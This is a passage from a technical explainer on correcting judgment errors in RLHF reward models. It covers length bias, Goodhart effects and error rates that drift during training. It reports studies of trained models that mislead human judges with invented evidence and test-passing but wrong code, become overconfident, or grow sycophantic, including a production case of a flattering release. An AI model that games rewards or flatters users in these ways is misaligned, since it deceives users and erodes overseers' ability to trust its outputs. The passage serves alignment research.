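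SelectiveRM is the same group's earlier method, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. TrainRef was the strongest of the 20 competing methods. On HelpSteer, the clean labels and the new loss together added only 0.057 to SelectiveRM's result without clean labels.

R² depends on the scale of predictions as well as their order, so some of these gains may come only from rescaling. The reported errors imply that about 90% of HelpSteer's test labels were in the same class. A model that couldn't tell these outputs apart would, if trained on clean labels, predict a 90% probability of that class for every output and have an R² of 0. If a fifth of the training labels were flipped, it would predict 74% for every output, and its R² would fall to −0.28. Correcting for the flip rate would bring R² back to 0 without reordering any outputs. Rescaling could account for most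 of the rise from −0.187 to 0.100 with a single error rate.

The further rise to 0.343 is better evidence that case-by-case rates matter, but the comparison changes two things at once, because the single-rate version also assumed that judges wrongly approve and wrongly reject equally often.

The researchers also trained two policies with GRPO on rewards from the PKU-SafeRLHF models and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. The scores are the share of responses that an AI judge called safe:

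| Policy and test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

Since GRPO normally cancels a uniform rescaling of rewards, these differences suggest that the correction changed the relative rewards of answers to the same prompt. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would have had a perfect score, and the researchers didn't report how helpful the policies remained. Training also lasted only 20 update steps.

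A bigger limitation is that the noise was simulated. The flip probabilities came from another reward model's predictions, so they depended on features of the text that a similar network could learn. Human judges may err for reasons that such features don't capture. The experiment also treated the datasets' original labels as the truth, although UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4. If the clean labels contained the same errors as the rest, the method would learn to reproduce those errors.

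The proof that the method finds the right error rates makes the strong assumption that every output has both correct and incorrect close neighbours. It needs this because, for any one output, approval = f + (s − f) × chance correct, so even if the chance of being correct is known, one equation has to determine two unknowns, s and f. In practice, the clean sample has to cover each kind of mistake. If it has no answers that repeat a certain myth, the method can't learn that judges tend to approve that myth.

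### Giving suspect judgments less weight

A developer who can't estimate error rates may still be able to recognise doubtful judgments. The method of Horter and colleagues gives each comparison a weight w, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. In the main experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30, so the weight drops sharply as D rises past 0.4. A D of 0.3 gives a weight of 0.95, and a D of 0.5 gives 0.05.

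The experiment used CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 questions meant to trigger 29 known biases. Each question had a right answer and an answer that the bias favours. To simulate biased annotators, the researchers included three labels for the biased answer and one for the right answer. A policy trained with equal weights gave the right answer about 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With the new weights, it was right 67.6% of the time, and 53.5% when the biased labels outnumbered the others by five to one.

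The researchers also tried fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all failed about as badly as a weight of 1. This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which three labels against the right answer and one for it, all with weight w, give the right answer a fitted lead of −1.1/w. A smaller w only makes the wrong answer's lead larger, which is again a rescaling. The right answer wins only if its one label has more than three times the weight of each label against it.

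The weights therefore have to depend on which answer the person chose. Weights based only on how likely a question is to trigger a bias treat the person who resists the bias the same as the people who don't. When the researchers tested such weights on BRU, a smaller dataset of 205 questions, accuracy was 9.4%, compared with 9.9% for equal weights.

This also shows why down-weighting can't reverse a bias that all judges share. If all four labels favoured the biased answer, any positive weight would push the reward toward it, and a weight of zero would leave no labels to learn from. Every question in the experiment had one correct label, but if no judge spots a flaw in an answer, the data contain none. The developer then needs an outside source of correct labels, or has to know the direction and size of the bias to subtract it.

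Much of the information about which answers were right came from the bias detector. On CogBias, the detector was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, which compared each pair in both orders and chose the more biased answer. For some types of bias it tended to choose the less biased answer instead, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples per type to identify these types and reverse its choices. After this correction, it was right on 82.2% of pairs. The trained policy improved by more than 80 percentage points on types of bias where the detector's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most one point on the four types where it was near chance.

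The study doesn't compare the method with the simpler option of training directly on the detector's verdicts. Weighting by the chosen answer could also do harm where the suspect answer is sometimes the better one. Suppose 60% of annotators rightly prefer a longer answer, but the detector mistakes their choices for length bias and gives each a weight of 0.2. The 40% who chose the shorter answer would then outweigh the majority.

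### Removing a feature's contribution

When a developer knows which feature causes the bias, the most direct correction is to subtract that feature's effect. If the feature is length, the simplest version regresses reward on length and subtracts the fitted slope times each answer's length. As in the earlier example with c and d, the slope reflects both judges' preference for length and the real merits of longer answers.

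The slope also depends on which answers go into the regression. Hard questions may get long answers with low rewards, so length and reward can be unrelated across a whole dataset even if the longer answer to each question tends to score higher. A correction fitted to the pooled data would then remove nothing, and training would still favor longer answers because it compares answers to the same question.

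Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a direction inside the reward model instead. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, from which its last step computes the reward. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model write longer versions of them, 477 words on average instead of 171. The average h of the long versions minus the average h of the short ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

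new h = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely. If the last step is a weighted sum, the correction subtracts an amount proportional to p·h from each answer's reward. In that case it is much like the regression, but it uses the model's internal measure of verbosity instead of a word count.

The researchers tested whether the length of a correct solution affected how often five reward models preferred it to an incorrect one. An older model, based on DeBERTa, favoured long solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data, preferred short wrong solutions to long correct ones. Removing the direction reduced both biases. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench2, removing the direction lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for one of the newer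 models.

In a test with 64 candidate answers per prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, a better result than a pooled regression gave. But the effect on quality was small. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but their average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

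The researchers used the same technique on the reward models' preference for confident answers. They appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, then measured how well a model's preference for high confidence correlated with picking the right answer across questions, where a higher correlation is better.

| Reward model | Nothing removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
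| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

For the two Llama models, removing the whole direction made the correlation much worse, because their response to stated confidence contained information about correctness. The developer has to choose α, and without gold labels has no way to know how much of the direction to remove.

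Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tested it on questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

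### Training on altered answers

A developer can also add training examples that separate quality from appearance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model list the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance. The model then rewrote answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version was labeled as preferred because of how the pair was made.

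Such rewrites also change other things, since a more complete answer is usually longer. The researchers therefore attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model has to learn that the remaining differences, including length, should not affect the score. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which features mislead the judges.

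On RewardBench, the average accuracy of a model based on Gemma-2-9B rose from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8% with the new method. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%. The largest gains over RRM were in safety (74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (87.3% to 94.4%). Results were mixed on the hardest chat questions, where a Bradley-Terry version of the same model scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%. The new method also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 tests that change an answer's wording or add irrelevant text. When each reward model was used to choose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated the new method's choice better 45% of the time, RRM's choice better 22% of the time, and the rest as ties.

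In the experiments, reward models trained with ties were more robust than one trained without them. This suggests that they learned more than how to detect when neither answer fits the question. A model that learned only that could predict the tie labels correctly and still give longer answers higher scores everywhere else.

The method's theory assumes that true quality depends only on the listed attributes and that each rewrite changes exactly one of them. In practice, a language model chooses the attributes and does the rewriting. If it treats a false claim as true, it may add that claim to an answer as an improvement, and the reward model will learn to score the new answer above the original.

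### Whether removing length is enough

All these methods can make a reward less sensitive to length, but they don't necessarily make it better at recognising quality. In the earlier example, the reward model saw quality only through a blurred reading, M = Q + e, and the best prediction of quality was 0.43M + 0.29L. That prediction explains 57% of the variation in quality among ordinary answers. There are two ways to take length out of it:

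| Reward | Variation in quality explained | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43M + 0.29L | 57% | Raises the reward |
| M alone | 50% | None |
| M − 0.5L, uncorrelated with length | 32% | Lowers the reward |

A developer gets the last version by requiring zero correlation between reward and length. It performs worst on ordinary answers because it penalises good answers for being longer, which in this example they really are. Using M alone is a reasonable compromise if the policy is likely to pad its answers. But half of the variation in M is still error, and another feature that correlates with quality, such as a confident tone, can take on the weight that length had.

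Measuring quality more precisely would help more. Halving the variance of e would raise the share that M explains from 50% to 67%, an increase larger than the share length originally contributed.

### When the model of the judge is wrong

Every correction relies on a model of how judges err, and that model will never be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much this matters for AI systems that infer a person's goals from their actions. These systems use the same kind of formula that Bradley-Terry applies to choices.

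They first show that, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions from a continuous range, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation and still have a true reward very far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown parameter. If the parameter is below 0.001, the person is vastly more likely than the model assumes to pick a number from one tiny interval. Otherwise the person behaves exactly as the model predicts. The interval can be so small that the difference hardly ever shows. But if the one observed number falls in it, the parameter is almost certainly below 0.001, and inference from the assumed model would miss this.

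Such a person is contrived, and the second result rules the case out. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward by at least some amount c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

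where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Under this assumption, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The assumption doesn't always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

Their experiments fit the optimistic result. In grid mazes, simulated people underestimated randomness or were short-sighted. In a lunar landing game, they misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, or were still learning to play. In both settings, small errors in the assumed model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten real people also played the landing game, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model came closer to a policy trained to imitate these players, the inferred reward improved steadily. But the reward in this game was a single number, the position of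 the landing pad, which is far simpler than the quality of an essay or a proof.

For comparisons between answers, the curvature c depends on how evenly judges split between them. If they choose answer A with probability p, then c is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split. Suppose judges overrate the longer of two equally good answers by 0.2, so they choose it 55% of the time. The divergence is 0.005, and the formula gives a squared error of 8 × 0.005 = 0.04, which matches the true error of 0.2. When judges choose one answer 99% of the time, the curvature is only about 0.01, and the same divergence allows an error of roughly 1. This is why a few misclicks on obvious pairs can distort the rewards so much. On close pairs, an error of 0.2 can still reverse the order of two answers whose true qualities differ by less than 0.2.

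## What happens when a model is trained on the corrected reward

A reward can be right on average and still be far too high for the outputs that training selects. Suppose the reward is R = Q + noise, where quality Q and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer samples 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). R has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winner's reward averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5. The reward's reliability is one half, so half of the winner's average reward is quality and half is noise.

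| Outputs sampled | Winner's average reward | Winner's average quality | Average quality if the reward had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Halving every reward to correct for this would not change which output scores highest. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model also splits the gain in reward evenly between quality and noise. With a penalty weight of β, the average reward rises by 2/β and the average quality by 1/β, so outputs keep getting better as selection gets stronger.

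### When a few errors are very large

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this last result depends on how rare large errors are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones, for which the chance of an error above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

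If the noise is normal, outputs with a reward above 10 have an average quality of about 5, because such a score is most likely when quality and noise are both exceptionally high. If instead the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, such a score is much more likely to come from one enormous error. The average quality of outputs that score above 10 is then only about 0.3, and it falls further toward that of an ordinary output as the score rises, to about 0.03 for outputs that score above 100.

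The penalty on divergence from the starting model doesn't prevent this. With the normal noise above, a policy must diverge by at least 0.25 to raise its average reward by 1. With the heavy-tailed noise, the starting model produces an error above 1,000 about once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such an error once in a thousand outputs also gains at least 1 on average, but its divergence is 0.013. If it instead produces errors of a million once in a million outputs, the divergence falls to 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach any reward this way with almost no divergence, while its true quality hardly changes.

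Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy's quality grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. Independence is a strong condition, and they think real reward models violate it. A reward model with a length bias violates this condition if longer answers are better or worse on average.

Measurements of two open reward models suggest light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The researchers also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. If a policy used the best of these sequences 1% of the time, it would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a divergence of over 13. These tests measured rewards, not errors, but very large errors would normally show up as very large rewards.

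A correction for judgment error can introduce large errors, because dividing by a small discrimination gap magnifies every mistake. If a developer estimates a separate gap for each output, selection will favour outputs whose estimated gap happens to be tiny. The developer can avoid the largest errors by restricting the corrected reward to between 0 and 1, since it is supposed to be a probability. A bounded reward also rules out the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues describe.

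### Error rates that change during training

So far we have assumed that the errors stay fixed while the policy searches for them. A correction based on measured error rates has a further weakness, because training leads the model to produce different outputs from those the developer used to measure the rates.

In the running example, judges verify half of the outputs (k = 0.5), with s = 0.9 and f = 0.4. Suppose training makes the outputs harder to check and more persuasive, so that k falls to 0.25 and f rises to 0.65, while s and the share of correct outputs stay the same.

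| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 80% |
| Estimated share correct, with the old s and f | 60% | 80% |
| Estimated share correct, with the current s and f | 60% | 60% |

The approval rate rises by 10 points although nothing has improved. The old correction divides that rise by a gap of 0.5, which gives an apparent improvement of 20 points, so a developer who made no correction would have been less misled about the change.

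Error rates can shift like this even if judges treat every output exactly as before. Of 1,000 outputs in the original example, judges approve 540 correct and 160 incorrect ones, and reject 60 correct and 240 incorrect ones. Suppose training removes half of the outputs that judges would reject, 30 correct and 120 incorrect, and changes nothing else. That leaves 570 correct outputs and 280 incorrect ones, so 67% are correct. Judges approve 160 of the 280 incorrect ones, so f has risen from 0.4 to 0.57. The approval rate is 82%, which the old correction converts into an estimate that 85% of outputs are correct.

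The false positive rate therefore depends on both the judges and the policy. Training on approval removes the mistakes that judges catch and leaves the ones they miss. If the policy stopped producing outputs that judges reject, judges would approve everything, 77% of the outputs would be correct, and the old correction would estimate that share at 120%. The developer could at least tell from this impossible result that the error rates were out of date.

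### Do people accept more wrong answers after training?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured people's error rates on outputs from before and after training. In one task, a language model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The correct answers to the questions came from several readers who had no time limit, and a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

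The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. For programs, they set the reward to 1 if the output passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human judgments almost as well as two people's judgments did with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

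Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
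| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. The judges didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

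When half of the outputs are correct, the discrimination gap equals 1 minus twice the error rate. Accuracy in the Chatbot Arena version was close to one half, so by this formula the gap fell from about 0.18 to about 0.04, and approval ended up almost unrelated to correctness.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on actual correctness, its wrong outputs misled judges far less often.

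Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this training setup when they tried to build on it, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The reward models scored each answer without access to the story, so they couldn't check whether it was right. The policy saw only the opening of each story, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens (pieces of words), while the stories averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened texts and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question.

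A policy in that position can hardly raise its reward by being right more often, but it can still raise it by arguing more persuasively. In their own run of the original setup, the trained policy chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the version of the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for most of the gain. The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, and this limit may have encouraged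 dense, unreadable programs.

Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model's information was limited on purpose, to simulate people who can't check everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that Wen's paper never mentions this. They repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

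The human error rates are therefore still valid measurements, but they describe a policy that usually couldn't find the right answer and was trained on a reward that couldn't identify it. They are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions that a reward model can check, but may be more relevant to outputs that are hard for everyone to check, where k is close to 0. We also can't tell from the repaired run what happened to f. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, as they did when the policy in the example dropped half of its rejected outputs, and nobody has measured how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers were.

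### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether removing a known bias from the reward before training avoids some of these problems. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO on a reward with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and ran the training four times at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
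| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of that confidence for right against wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended. But the policy also became more confident while getting more answers wrong, and its confidence predicted its errors less well. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change, so a developer who tested only on MMLU would have concluded that the correction had worked.

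The researchers' explanation is that expressions of doubt add words and reward models tend to give them lower scores, so a model can easily shorten an answer by leaving them out. They call this reward bias substitution. It may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because a shorter answer also gives a model less room to reason before it reaches a conclusion.

Whether a correction has such side effects depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each with a variance of 1 and normally distributed among the starting model's outputs. A developer removes length from the reward. The average of any other feature then changes by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. With β at 1, four starting models give four different results:

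| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Overconfidence replaces length, and quality falls |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

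The reward model, the correction and the test set can be identical in all four cases. Every score that a developer computes on the test set is then also identical, including accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, and any combination of scores. Lamparth and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no test on a fixed set of outputs can certify a correction. The proof holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in the set, because the developer still lacks information about outputs outside it.

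The researchers' remedy is to test on the trained policy's outputs. The developer trains one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compares the true quality of their outputs and the features that the correction wasn't supposed to change. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeating the comparison with at least two different starting models. Best-of-N selection with the corrected reward can substitute for a full training run and takes less compute.

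Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing biases from rewards or preference training, and none reported all of this evidence. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Twelve others found that the trained policy's outputs improved but didn't measure the side effects. Most of those results are still consistent with the corrections having succeeded completely.

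In one retest, a published length calibration cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole benchmark. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five reward models favoured short answers after the calibration. In three of these four, the bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured long or short answers.

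The remedy also covers only features that someone thought to measure, and it requires knowing the true quality of new outputs. A developer who used a reward model's scores as the true quality would be testing the correction with the kind of measurement it was meant to fix.

### Agreement with the user

Length is also connected with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in their training experiment.

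Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among those answers, where r is the reward, and m₀ the average among answers that correct the user. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

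Agreement rises if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose 30% of answers agree with the user's false suggestion, each earns a reward 1 point higher than the answers that correct the user, and β is 1. After training, 54% agree. If the model had already resisted nearly all false suggestions, with only 1% of answers agreeing, training would raise that share to just 2.7%.

When the penalty on divergence is strong, the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers are enough to predict which kind training makes more common. With a weaker penalty, a few high-scoring answers can decide this. For example, if answers correcting the user all score 0, while a tenth of the agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score −0.5, the agreeing answers score lower on average, at −0.15. Training makes them slightly rarer when β, the strength of the penalty, is 10, but raises their share from 30% to 52%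 when β is 1. A reward that appears to discourage sycophancy in a short, cautious training run can therefore encourage it in a longer one.

If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that judges choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if they win nine comparisons by 55% to 45% and lose the tenth by 99% to 1%, their average reward is 0.28 lower.

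To find out how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers took many questions in which the user suggests something false and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. Selection should therefore improve honesty on most questions, but its overall effect depends on the size of the increases and reductions. In the pair of models they compared, the RLHF-trained model was more sycophantic than the one it started from.

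Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts β·log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing answer whenever the user is wrong and m₁ exceeds m₀. In the first example, the correction is 1 point, which returns agreement to 30%. They haven't tested it in training. Applying it requires knowing which users are wrong and having software that detects agreement. The policy could exploit that software's mistakes, for example by supporting a false claim with selectively chosen facts.

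### A case from production

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

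OpenAI's standard evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such a test and treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch.

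The user trial could not independently check the new reward, because both relied on what users liked in the moment. If flattery raises ratings in training, it also raises them in the trial. The only warning came from the experts, who were a different kind of judge.

Thumbs-up ratings may also be unusually prone to this error, because the person with the mistaken belief is the one who rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses than when separate judges do, but nobody has tested this. The case shows that a sycophantic update can pass tests based on approval. It's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

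### Reweighting the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a way to adjust for the change in outputs without collecting new labels. The developer retrains the reward model partway through training and gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write answer A, and three times as likely to write answer B, the comparison between A and B gets a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. With unlimited data, this gives the reward model that fits best on the current outputs.

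One test of the method used summaries, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. A small policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary training and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of retraining. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights may have contributed little to the improvement. Extreme weights make estimates unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened theirs by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. They also changed the penalty after each round so that it kept the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original model. In a single run, the new penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

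The instability gets worse quickly as training goes on. In the example with normal quality and noise, 10,000 labelled outputs weighted to match a policy trained with β at 1 carry about as much information as 1,350 equally weighted ones. With β at 0.5, they carry about as much as 3. Lamparth and colleagues likewise warn that using weights to test a correction works only while the starting model still produces the trained policy's typical outputs fairly often.

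Reweighting works when training only changes the mix of familiar outputs. In the example where the policy dropped half of its rejected outputs, a developer could give each rejected output in the old gold-labelled sample a weight of one half and recover the new f of 0.57. But if training has produced a new kind of persuasive output, the old sample contains no examples of it to reweight. Reweighting also leaves every label unchanged, so if judges wrongly approved an output before training, it may only make their mistake count for more.

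### Asking people again

The other response is to collect fresh judgments as the policy changes. This is already common, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* describes repeated retraining of the reward model as a regular part of newer RLHF methods. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports the practice with a theoretical bound, which implies that collecting preferences on outputs closer to the policy's own can reduce the part of the reward model's error caused by a mismatch between its training data and the outputs it scores. The analysis doesn't give the number of new labels a developer needs.

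Fresh judgments correct a reward model that has mispredicted what people will say about new outputs, but they don't correct the people's own mistakes. In the shifted running example, fresh judgments would show that judges now approve 80% of outputs, the same rate as if 80% were correct and the error rates hadn't changed. A reward model refitted to those judgments would predict the judges' mistakes more accurately, and the policy could exploit those mistakes more efficiently. OpenAI's user trial collected fresh judgments of the new model's outputs, and they made the release look better.

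The developer needs fresh gold labels, if anyone can supply them. If experts checked a random sample of 200 of the trained policy's outputs, as many as in the earlier calibration example, they could easily tell 60% from 80% and see that the improvement was false.

Updating the correction takes more work, because only incorrect outputs provide information about f. To measure an f of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.05, the experts have to find about 90 incorrect outputs, which means checking about 230 outputs if 40% are wrong. They have to repeat this whenever training changes the outputs substantially. If the policy improves until 95% of its outputs are correct, they need to check about 1,800 outputs each time.

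## When nobody can supply the right answer

A developer can get new gold labels only while somebody can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. As AI systems take on harder work, such as long proofs or plans for new research, people may be able to check a smaller share of it. In the checking-and-guessing model, this would lower k, the probability that a judge establishes whether an output is correct. When judges can't verify an output, they approve it with probability a.

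The discrimination gap equals k in this model, so the Rogan-Gladen correction multiplies the variance by 1/k², which is 4 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.1. In the table below, a is 0.8 and the developer knows both k and a exactly.

| k | Approval rate if 60% are correct | Approval rate if 90% are correct | Judgments needed for a standard error of 2 points, if 60% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
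| 0.5 | 70% | 85% | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 81% | 42,900 |
| 0.01 | 79.8% | 80.1% | about 4 million |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | No number is enough |

In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates too. With 200 gold labels and 1,000 further judgments, the standard error is 6.2 points when k is 0.5 and 32 points when k is 0.1. At 32 points, the 95% confidence interval covers every share from 0% to 100%. Small changes in trust also shift the estimate more when k is low. If a rises from 0.80 to 0.82 without the developer noticing, the estimated share of correct outputs rises by 2 points when k is 0.5 and by 18 points when k is 0.1.

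When k is 0, approval carries no information about correctness. Real judges may have hunches that favour correct outputs, but without gold labels the developer can't tell whether they do.

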